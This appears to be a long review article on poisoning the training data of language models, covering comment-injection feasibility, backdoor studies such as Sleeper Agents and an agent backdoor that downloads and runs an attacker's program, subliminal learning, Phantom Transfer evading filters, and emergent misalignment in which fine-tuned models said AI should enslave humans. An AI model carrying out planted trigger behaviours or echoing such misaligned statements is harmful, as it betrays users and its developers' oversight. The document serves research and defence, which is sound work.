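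Other factors make the attack harder. The injections were simulated because spamming thousands of real websites would have harmed them. A comment section in a saved page doesn't prove that the site accepts new comments from strangers, and in a larger sample, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments had forms that required no account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of pages to try would rise to about 800,000. Saved pages also don't show whether a site's server filters spam, and Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform, with its default settings. The calculation also assumes that a crawler returns after the comment goes up and before a moderator deletes it. Finally, it covers only one developer's filters, while the large AI companies have their own crawlers and do not disclose how they filter.

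I would put more weight on the order of magnitude than on the 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the archive that has a comment section, so the smaller attack is the realistic one. Someone who runs their own websites, as the Pravda network does, doesn't need to plant text on other people's sites, but their pages still have to attract a crawler and pass the filters.

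Developers could make comments less useful to an attacker by stripping them out during text extraction or filtering them separately from the article. They could also compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. These measures could also remove good text, such as corrections and technical answers.

### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that buying online advertisements doesn't work as a way to poison training data, although it can put an attacker's words on thousands of websites. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, and at that point an automated advertisement is usually an empty box with instructions for holding an auction. Of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were such empty boxes, and none contained a text advertisement.

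Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the slots then filled, but about three-quarters of them held a separate embedded page. Browsers isolate embedded pages from the page around them for security, so the advertiser's words never became part of the main page's text. The few slots with ordinary text held Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. These results do not cover sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and places in the page itself, but buying those in large numbers would be difficult.

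### Rewriting the data with a model

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They took poisoned documents that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

The rewriting removed almost everything that looked artificial. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetition of a question survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers meant to weaken a model's safeguards survived in 70% of documents, but the meaningless trigger string attached to them survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company's products were better than a rival's survived 65.3% of the time.

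So rewriting is a fairly good defence against backdoors with nonsense triggers but a poor one against propaganda, as one would expect, because the rewriting model is told to preserve the meaning and a false claim is part of the meaning. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often than a nonsense string, but the experiment did not test one. Graf and colleagues chose product preferences for their own training experiments partly because meaning survives rewriting, and found that the planted comments did shift small models' preferences.

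### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly, to damage AI models or to discourage companies from collecting it. Nightshade, a tool for artists that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, makes changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that are meant to teach an image generator the wrong association. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs might draw something else when asked for a dog.

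Poison Fountain, an initiative that began in January 2026, tries to poison the training data of language models. It asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned material, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which reproduces part of a report by The Register. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the material includes computer code with subtle logical errors. According to Futurism, The Register's source said the members work for major US AI companies. Their stated motive is a belief that machine intelligence threatens humanity.

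When website owners agree to host poisoned text, the attacker doesn't have to find another way to get it onto a page. Code with a small logical error also looks much like correct code, so filters like those used for Dolma 3 would be unlikely to reject it. But developers can follow the same public links and learn what to exclude.

The project's supporters rely on research showing that a small amount of poison can do serious damage, but that research mostly concerns narrow effects, such as misclassifying one picture or reacting to one trigger. Making a model worse at programming in general is more ambitious, because working code far outnumbers the faulty examples. Carlini and colleagues also note that large models tolerate a lot of random error in their training data.

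The press reports on Poison Fountain date from its first weeks, too early for any effect on a newly trained model to appear. Even later, an effect would be hard to demonstrate, because companies rarely disclose what they trained on and a model could write slightly worse code than expected for many other reasons.

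## Backdoors learned from poisoned data

A model can learn a backdoor without conflicting with the clean data in its training set, whereas an attempt to make it worse at programming in general has to compete with that data. If the poisoned examples all contain a string that appears nowhere else, the model can reduce its error on them by learning to react to that string. The clean examples don't contain the string, so this doesn't increase the model's error on them, and they don't train it to stop reacting. Its ordinary behaviour stays almost the same.

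*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a backdoored model as two networks side by side, one doing the ordinary job and the other detecting the trigger and overriding the result. An attacker usually can't add a second network, since the customer chooses the design, so Gu and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could make a single network do both jobs. They added one bright pixel to the corner of some images of handwritten digits and changed their labels. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while the network misread more than 99.9% of the marked digits in the way they had chosen.

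They then trained a detector of American road signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit if the sign had a small yellow square on it. This worked on 90% of the test images and on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it. In one of the last layers of the road-sign networks, three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present, so the training had evidently taught the networks to detect the trigger.

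Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they measure accuracy on typical inputs, which don't contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than three quadrillion possible three-token triggers. But tests can pick up a backdoor's side effects. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%. That drop would look suspicious beside the accuracy of a network trained on clean data, but someone who has paid another company to train a network usually has no clean version for comparison.

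*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates these effects exactly for a single artificial neuron. The attacker chooses what share π of one class of examples to poison and how far the trigger shifts an input from its normal position (the trigger strength α). The loss of ordinary accuracy grows with π², so halving the poison cuts the loss to a quarter, and at small doses the loss is almost zero. The loss is this small because the poison moves the neuron's output in a way that helps one class of clean inputs about as much as it hurts the other.

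The trigger strength α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2) if the neuron can only reweigh its existing features, but only in proportion to π^(−1/4) if it can learn a new one. An attacker who cuts the number of poisoned examples to a hundredth therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong if the features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the neuron can learn a new one. Small image classifiers showed the same pattern. The result is harder to apply to language models, because a trigger string is either present or absent and has no obvious strength.

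### From road signs to *Sleeper Agents*

A backdoor can partly survive further training. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network that recognized American road signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a network that had never been backdoored, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

The question matters more for language models, because developers train them further after pretraining. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model to have two backdoors, one of which made it insert vulnerabilities into code. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.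 But Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, a stage that someone who only posts text on the web can't easily tamper with.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poison, then turned them into chatbots. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. A backdoor that made the model write gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poison, but backdoors that switched off the model's refusals mostly disappeared.

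### The 250-document result

In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If an attacker always needed to poison a fixed share of the data, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead.

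Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it met the trigger. Anthropic explains that gibberish is easy to measure in a model that has only had pretraining. Researchers can't reliably measure a backdoor that produces insecure code until they have fine-tuned the model to write code.

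The researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 10 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor.

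The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest, so the largest model learned the backdoor from a share more than 20 times smaller.

The number of poisoned documents needed varied slightly between models. With 250, the smallest model learned the backdoor last, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. The two largest models began to react after 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which suggests that the runs with 100 had only slightly too few.

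Document length also matters. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of about 37 words, like those in Graf and colleagues' simulation, would have the same effect as 250 documents of 1,680 tokens. Anthropic thinks the finding about 250 documents helps attackers less than it might seem to, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a particular training set.

### Order, density and further training

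Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers released copies from many points in its training. When they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Starting a quarter, half or nearly all of the way through pretraining made no difference.

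Models needed more poisoned examples when each batch (the group of examples behind one update of the weights) contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. When they poisoned whole batches, the model took about four batches of 1,024 examples to learn the language switch, so 250 is not always enough.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Over the same range of dataset sizes, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German in more than 80% of triggered trials after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

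Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more updates. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, a pattern they could not explain. Freshly poisoned models also sometimes reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training removed these reactions much faster than it removed the backdoor, which would help an attacker.

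A simulated alignment stage worked far better. The researchers trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, which reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. But this training opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples that oppose it, unless the planted behaviour is something that safety training already covers, such as answering harmful requests.

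### A planted command in a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive until the model was in use, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by issuing commands to a computer, using clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so a single fixed command allows many different attacks.

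One trigger was a string of rare characters. An attacker would have to put this string somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on the company's own machines, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant anything after training.

In the same study, poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, were much more effective than sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. With the path trigger and the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests using the prose documents and 3.2% using the conversations.

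Hu and colleagues gave each model about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and had it answer each one 32 times. Their main measure is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. The single-attempt rate is the share of all answers that contained it. The table gives both measures for the prose poison after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

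| Model size (weights) | Path trigger, at least 1 in 32 | Path trigger, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Success rose with model size on both measures, but results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. For the middle-sized model with the path trigger, the main measure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

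Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt measure because an agent in use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But repeating one request 32 times is different from encountering the trigger in 32 different requests. With the rare string, the largest model's successes were concentrated in a few requests, so only 10.5% of requests had any. The average success rate per attempt was 1.8%, so an attacker whose trigger reached 32 different requests of this kind would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.982³²). The single-attempt rate is therefore more useful for estimating the risk across many users.

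The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never issued the command, even when the trigger was present. After post-training, the poisoned models never issued it on 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the researchers removed the rare string from the triggered requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The poison did not reduce general ability. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

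The controls for the path trigger are less complete. It was tested with requests for help setting something up, and running a downloaded script is a natural response to those. For the rare string, the researchers excluded such requests because they might set off the behaviour on their own. They don't report how the models responded to setup requests that mentioned another company's path. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the kind of request, and the path may be a less precise trigger than it appears.

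Smaller doses had much weaker effects. Hu and colleagues trained the largest model once at each of several poison rates, using the rare string. The share of requests with at least one success was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% at 0.01% poison and 1.4% at 0.0005%, the lowest rate at which the backdoor still appeared. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. The lowest rate amounted to 2,500 poisoned documents, and the single-attempt success rate there was 0.07%. They also trained five models, covering both triggers, on data with 250 poisoned documents, and none issued the command after post-training.

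The 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish were therefore not enough to produce a specific command after post-training. The documents in this experiment were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, and the full dose was 500,000 documents. If 0.13% of attempted comments reach the training set, as Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try to comment on nearly 400 million web pages to place 500,000 documents, or about 2 million to place 2,500.

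### Whether larger models keep more of the poison

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean instruction tuning, which seems to contradict Hu and colleagues. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked which of two answers, identical except for the brand, each model rated as more probable. At a dose of 0.1%, the poison moved the pretrained models 19 to 21 percentage points towards the favoured brand, whatever their size. After clean instruction tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or 40%, and the largest kept 2.6 of its 19.0 points, or 14%.

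| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A preference between brands, with no trigger | A fixed command after a trigger |
| Measure | Which of two answers the model rates as more probable | Whether the model issues the command |
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion weights | 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights |
| Training data | About 40 tokens per weight, so it grows with the model | 100 billion tokens for every model |
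| Poison at the 0.1% dose | 2.6 million to 52 million tokens, repeating 40 short texts | 100 million tokens in 500,000 documents |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning on chat and safety examples | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |

The amount of poison doesn't explain the disagreement, because Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 20 times as much as their smallest and still retained less. The use of 32 attempts doesn't explain it either, because Hu and colleagues' single-attempt rate also rises with model size.

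A better explanation is that only Graf and colleagues measured how much each model kept, by comparing every model before and after post-training. Hu and colleagues could not do this properly, because a model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests. With the path trigger, their largest model's success rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after the first stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues' larger models may have learned more from the poison during pretraining. Graf and colleagues' results at the lowest dose, 0.001%, fit this idea: the shift in the pretrained models grew from 3.0 points in the smallest to 11.2 in the largest.

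Clean data is also more likely to counteract a planted preference than a backdoor. Web pages contain many opinions about Boeing and Airbus, and instruction tuning may teach a model to compare companies more evenly, but the clean data doesn't include the attacker's trigger or command. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training taught their agents to use tools without correcting the false belief planted by the poisoned data. The variety of their documents may also have helped, since a model trained on a rule in many settings is more likely to apply it in a new one.

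The decline that Graf and colleagues found is uncertain. Each score is based on 60 comparisons, so the 2.6 points that remained in the largest model represent fewer than two answers. Zhang and colleagues, whose brand pairs Graf and colleagues used, found that planted beliefs did survive post-training in experiments that included models of up to 7 billion weights. A direct test would plant a preference and a triggered command in the same models, with the same dose and the same post-training.

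### Damage to ordinary performance

A large enough dose of poison makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this general damage depends on the dose. They trained language models with larger shares of poison than backdoor studies use, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed a power law:

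Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned, C is a constant, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as ε falls. Cutting ε to a tenth of its value reduces the damage to a hundredth if a is 2, to a tenth if a is 1, and only to about a third if a is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent a should normally be 2 if a little poison shifts a fully trained model smoothly away from its best settings, because very small shifts from the optimum barely worsen its performance. Seddik and Seddik's neuron loses accuracy in this way. But the exponents that Halder and colleagues measured in language models were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training.

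Their explanation is that rare, extreme examples can carry a lot of useful information, so a training method that limits the influence of these examples keeps out some poison but also loses some useful information. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, and this can produce a fractional exponent. In their simplified mathematical model, the exponent also depends on the amount of data. For one typical setting (a tail parameter q of 2), it is q/(q + 2) = 0.5 when the data grows in proportion to the model, and 2 − 2/q = 1 when data is far more plentiful. They suggest that stopping training after a finite time similarly limits the influence of extreme examples in language models, but this remains a hypothesis.

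Their theory is about whether poison does visible damage, and they did not measure any backdoor's success. It can't settle the disagreement over model size or predict how many documents an attacker needs, but it gives a reason to be careful about extending a curve from one model size or stage of training to another.

### Frontier-scale models

None of these experiments used a model close to the size of today's leading systems. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and Souly and colleagues tested it only before post-training and only with a backdoor that makes it output gibberish. The largest model that Hu and colleagues turned into an agent had 4 billion. In a training set as large as Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens, less than a twentieth of the smallest share that worked in their tests. The number of documents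 needed may stay the same at that scale, but no one has tested this.

Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack's success rate was still rising at 4 billion weights. They extrapolate from three model sizes and don't account for the extra stage of training on high-quality data that many developers now add after the main pretraining. That stage could weaken a backdoor or leave it intact.

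The payloads were also simple. Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are much easier to learn than a subtle security flaw adapted to each program that a coding assistant edits. *Sleeper Agents* used fine-tuning to produce insecure code, but Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that poisoned pretraining data can plant tailored flaws of this kind.

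## Harmful traits carried by data that looks harmless

In the backdoor experiments described so far, anyone reading the poisoned text could have seen the behaviour it taught, whether that was gibberish, a switch into German or a command to download a program. Developers who screen their data assume that an example that teaches a model something harmful will itself look harmful, or at least odd, so they can delete it before training.

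*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested the main methods for detecting poisoned data. A word-frequency filter flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect dataset compared with a trusted one. Anomaly detectors turn each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for examples that lie far from the rest or form their own cluster. A model judge is a language model that reads the examples and removes suspicious ones. These methods can work very well. When an attacker marked poisoned examples with the trigger word "BadMagick", the word filter and the judge each found all of them, although the judge also removed 6% of the other examples.

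### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. They told a model (the teacher) that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything else and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. They also trained a control student on lists from a model without the owl instruction, to measure how much of the change came from training on numbers in general. The effect also occurred when the data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

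Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and added new traits. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, 10,000 of which were used for training. In the most striking case, the student of a Trump-loving teacher named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so screening data this way would barely beat guessing.

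The effect is uneven. One of the three models, Ministral 8B, hardly changed, and some Qwen students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the control did. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar variation in models that also process images.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that explains part of this. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, give a simplified version in which the teacher's trait is a small vector Δ added to the model's internal activity. On average, the student's first step is proportional to FΔ. The matrix F records how strongly each possible change to the model affects its predictions on the training text.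 The overlap between this step and the trait is

Δ · FΔ = Σ λᵢδᵢ² ≥ 0

Here δᵢ is the size of the trait along the i-th principal direction of F, and λᵢ ≥ 0 is how much the predictions respond to a change in that direction. The sum can't be negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher. The text doesn't have to mention owls; the predictions about numbers only have to depend slightly on the same internal activity as the preference. But the student may not move far enough for anyone to notice.

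Recovering the trait also takes a lot of text. Chen and colleagues found that even with tens of thousands of number lists, the student recovered the trait only partly, because each written number is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities. When the student had access to the probabilities, a few hundred lists were enough to recover Δ almost exactly.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction in the model's internal activity carries most of the trait. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost none of the preference.

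### Different base models and other limits

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more closely with small models whose developers had varied one ingredient at a time. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured how many percentage points these students had shifted.

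| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median shift among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually small without one. Among the exceptions, one student with different starting weights and data order shifted by 61 points.

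Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect matters much in practice. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training but only 12.9% with no prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the weights, but their model had only 160 million. Nobody has settled how strong the effect is in the full-scale training that large companies do.

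One defence is to ban the numbers that carry the trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried this with a slug-loving teacher model that wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. After they banned that, it began to write too many 3s as the third digit. An excess reappeared like this in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format. In one test, the widest ban left 81% of the difference between two teachers' outputs, but student models learned only a quarter as much of the trait. Kim and Choi present altering the responsible circuit inside the teacher as the better remedy, but it only halved the amount learned. Both measures have to be applied while the teacher is generating the data, so someone who buys the finished data cannot use them.

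### Inductive backdoors

Nobody can read a preference in a list of numbers, but harmful traits can also come from readable facts that seem innocent one at a time. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), researchers at Truthful AI and the training programme MATS fine-tuned a model on 90 details matching Hitler's biography, such as a birthplace in Austria and a liking for Wagner. According to Banerjee, none of the details identified him on its own, but the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

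In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on data matching the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator of the first film. They called this an inductive backdoor because the model infers both the trigger and the payload, presumably from what it learned about the films in pretraining, so a reviewer could read every training example without finding either.

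But a reviewer who considers the examples together has a better chance of detecting the attack. Draganov and colleagues gave a model judge a full description of the attack, and it found every example in the Hitler dataset and in a related one about Israeli dishes. A word filter that compared the data with a clean version found all of the Hitler examples but none of the dish examples. An ordinary developer wouldn't know what to tell the judge, so these results show what is possible with inside knowledge.

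A cautious developer might train a trial model on a supplier's data and check it for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this test can miss a backdoor. In the experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

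Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the Michael lists links the German influence to the task of continuing numbers, so the influence doesn't appear in conversation. The ordinary lists involve the same task without the influence, so a model also trained on them would link the influence to the name Michael instead.

The same pattern appeared with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, which can make a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 such names, at most 10% of answers to Michael showed the old-fashioned persona. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised this to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another. A supplier's data can therefore pass a trial on its own and still produce a backdoor when the developer combines it with clean data from elsewhere.

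### What screening missed in Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues built datasets of replies to ordinary instructions that gave models trained on them a hidden fondness for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Unlike most subliminal learning, the attack worked across model families. Data written by Google's Gemma 3 passed the trait to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Word filters and model judges caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when set up with inside knowledge of the attack. The basic word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of clean examples and the basic judge 7.8%, so they did little better than chance.

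The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on the screened data. In the first column, the researchers screened the data only by deleting a tenth of the examples at random. In the last column, another model had reworded every reply. Models trained on clean data named the target close to 0% of the time.

| Target | Random deletion | Judge told about the attack | Every reply reworded |
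|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but rewording sometimes had a larger effect. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, although the rate for the United Kingdom rose. A classifier trained on examples of the same four poisons eliminated the effect for Stalin in that model but not for the other three, and four anomaly detectors all failed.

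The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and success depended on their share of the data. Two thousand poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. By contrast, the backdoors of Souly and colleagues depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. A supplier who provides only a small part of the training data might therefore achieve much less. The payload, a stated favourite, was also much milder than sabotaged code, and nobody formally tested whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

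Draganov and colleagues suspect that all language models learn similar associations between styles of wording and subjects, and that the poison works through these associations. If so, the replies carry some meaning related to the target, but it is too faint for the tested judges to recognise.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Training data can also cause broad harm with no attacker involved. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended illegal acts. The original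 GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

Models trained in the same way on secure code did not change like this. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent matters, because an assistant that inserts flaws without telling the user looks malicious, and the model generalises from that.

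Other researchers got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations of extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. Most of this data was at least partly artificial. Training on real human mistakes also caused broad misalignment, but those models tended to become incoherent as well.

A contractor who delivers careless code could therefore do some of the same damage as a saboteur. The experiment exaggerates the danger, because every answer in it was flawed, while a real delivery would mix flawed and sound code. A security scanner could also find many of the flaws. But a developer who regards insecure code as a minor quality problem may have no reason to expect anything worse from it.

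The result with requested code suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. Clarke and colleagues tried this with 970 training examples, varying the share that showed an assistant cheating on the way its work was graded. When all the examples showed cheating, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the special instruction, about the same as before training. When four-fifths were clean, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%. The rate under a normal prompt stayed near the original level, so the remedy protected ordinary users but left an unintended weak backdoor.

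### Data from contractors and other models

These findings matter most for post-training, where developers use fewer examples and commission many of them. Banerjee points out that an attacker needs inside access because most of this data is private, but that an insider can study the filters and write poisoned examples to get past them. A contractor who supplies examples already has part of that access.

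Some models are trained on data written by another company's model. Olmo 3, for example, learned from answers by QwQ and DeepSeek R1. Because Olmo 3 has a different base model from theirs, it has some protection against subliminal learning, though less against attacks like Phantom Transfer. A developer who trains a copy of a model on that model's own outputs lacks this protection. Banerjee worries that an attacker could get a company to train on data from a compromised version of its own model.

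In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for what should come next, so there may be no suspicious text to screen. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed to the student this way too, and that a few hundred distinct passages, reused many times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

### Defences beyond screening

Inspecting the data may not reveal a harmful trait, so a developer can look more closely at where the data came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining filters with auditable records of which data went into a model and who supplied it. Those records would help an investigator trace a bad batch, but they also have to cover how the developer selected the data, because selection alone may instil a trait. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long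 and Paulo (2026) trained a small Llama model on numbers from an ordinary random generator rather than a teacher model. Leaving out a chosen 27% of the numbers raised the rate at which the model named the elephant as its favourite animal from 17% to 80%. Leaving out a random 27% made almost no difference.

Developers can also use a teacher with a different base model from the student's. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that this would weaken most subliminal effects, but it would rule out using the developer's own model as a teacher. It wouldn't stop Phantom Transfer or an inductive backdoor, because neither depends on a shared base model.

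Banerjee also proposes running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If a poisoned example contains a trigger, the model will process it again and may produce the hidden behaviour. This requires a tamper-proof copy of the data, a lot of computing power and some idea of which behaviours to look for, though Banerjee thinks only a few are truly dangerous. The method should work best on conventional backdoors. It would probably miss the Terminator model's backdoor, because the year that triggers it is not in the training data. A student model that has acquired a preference for owls may also show nothing unusual while continuing lists of numbers.

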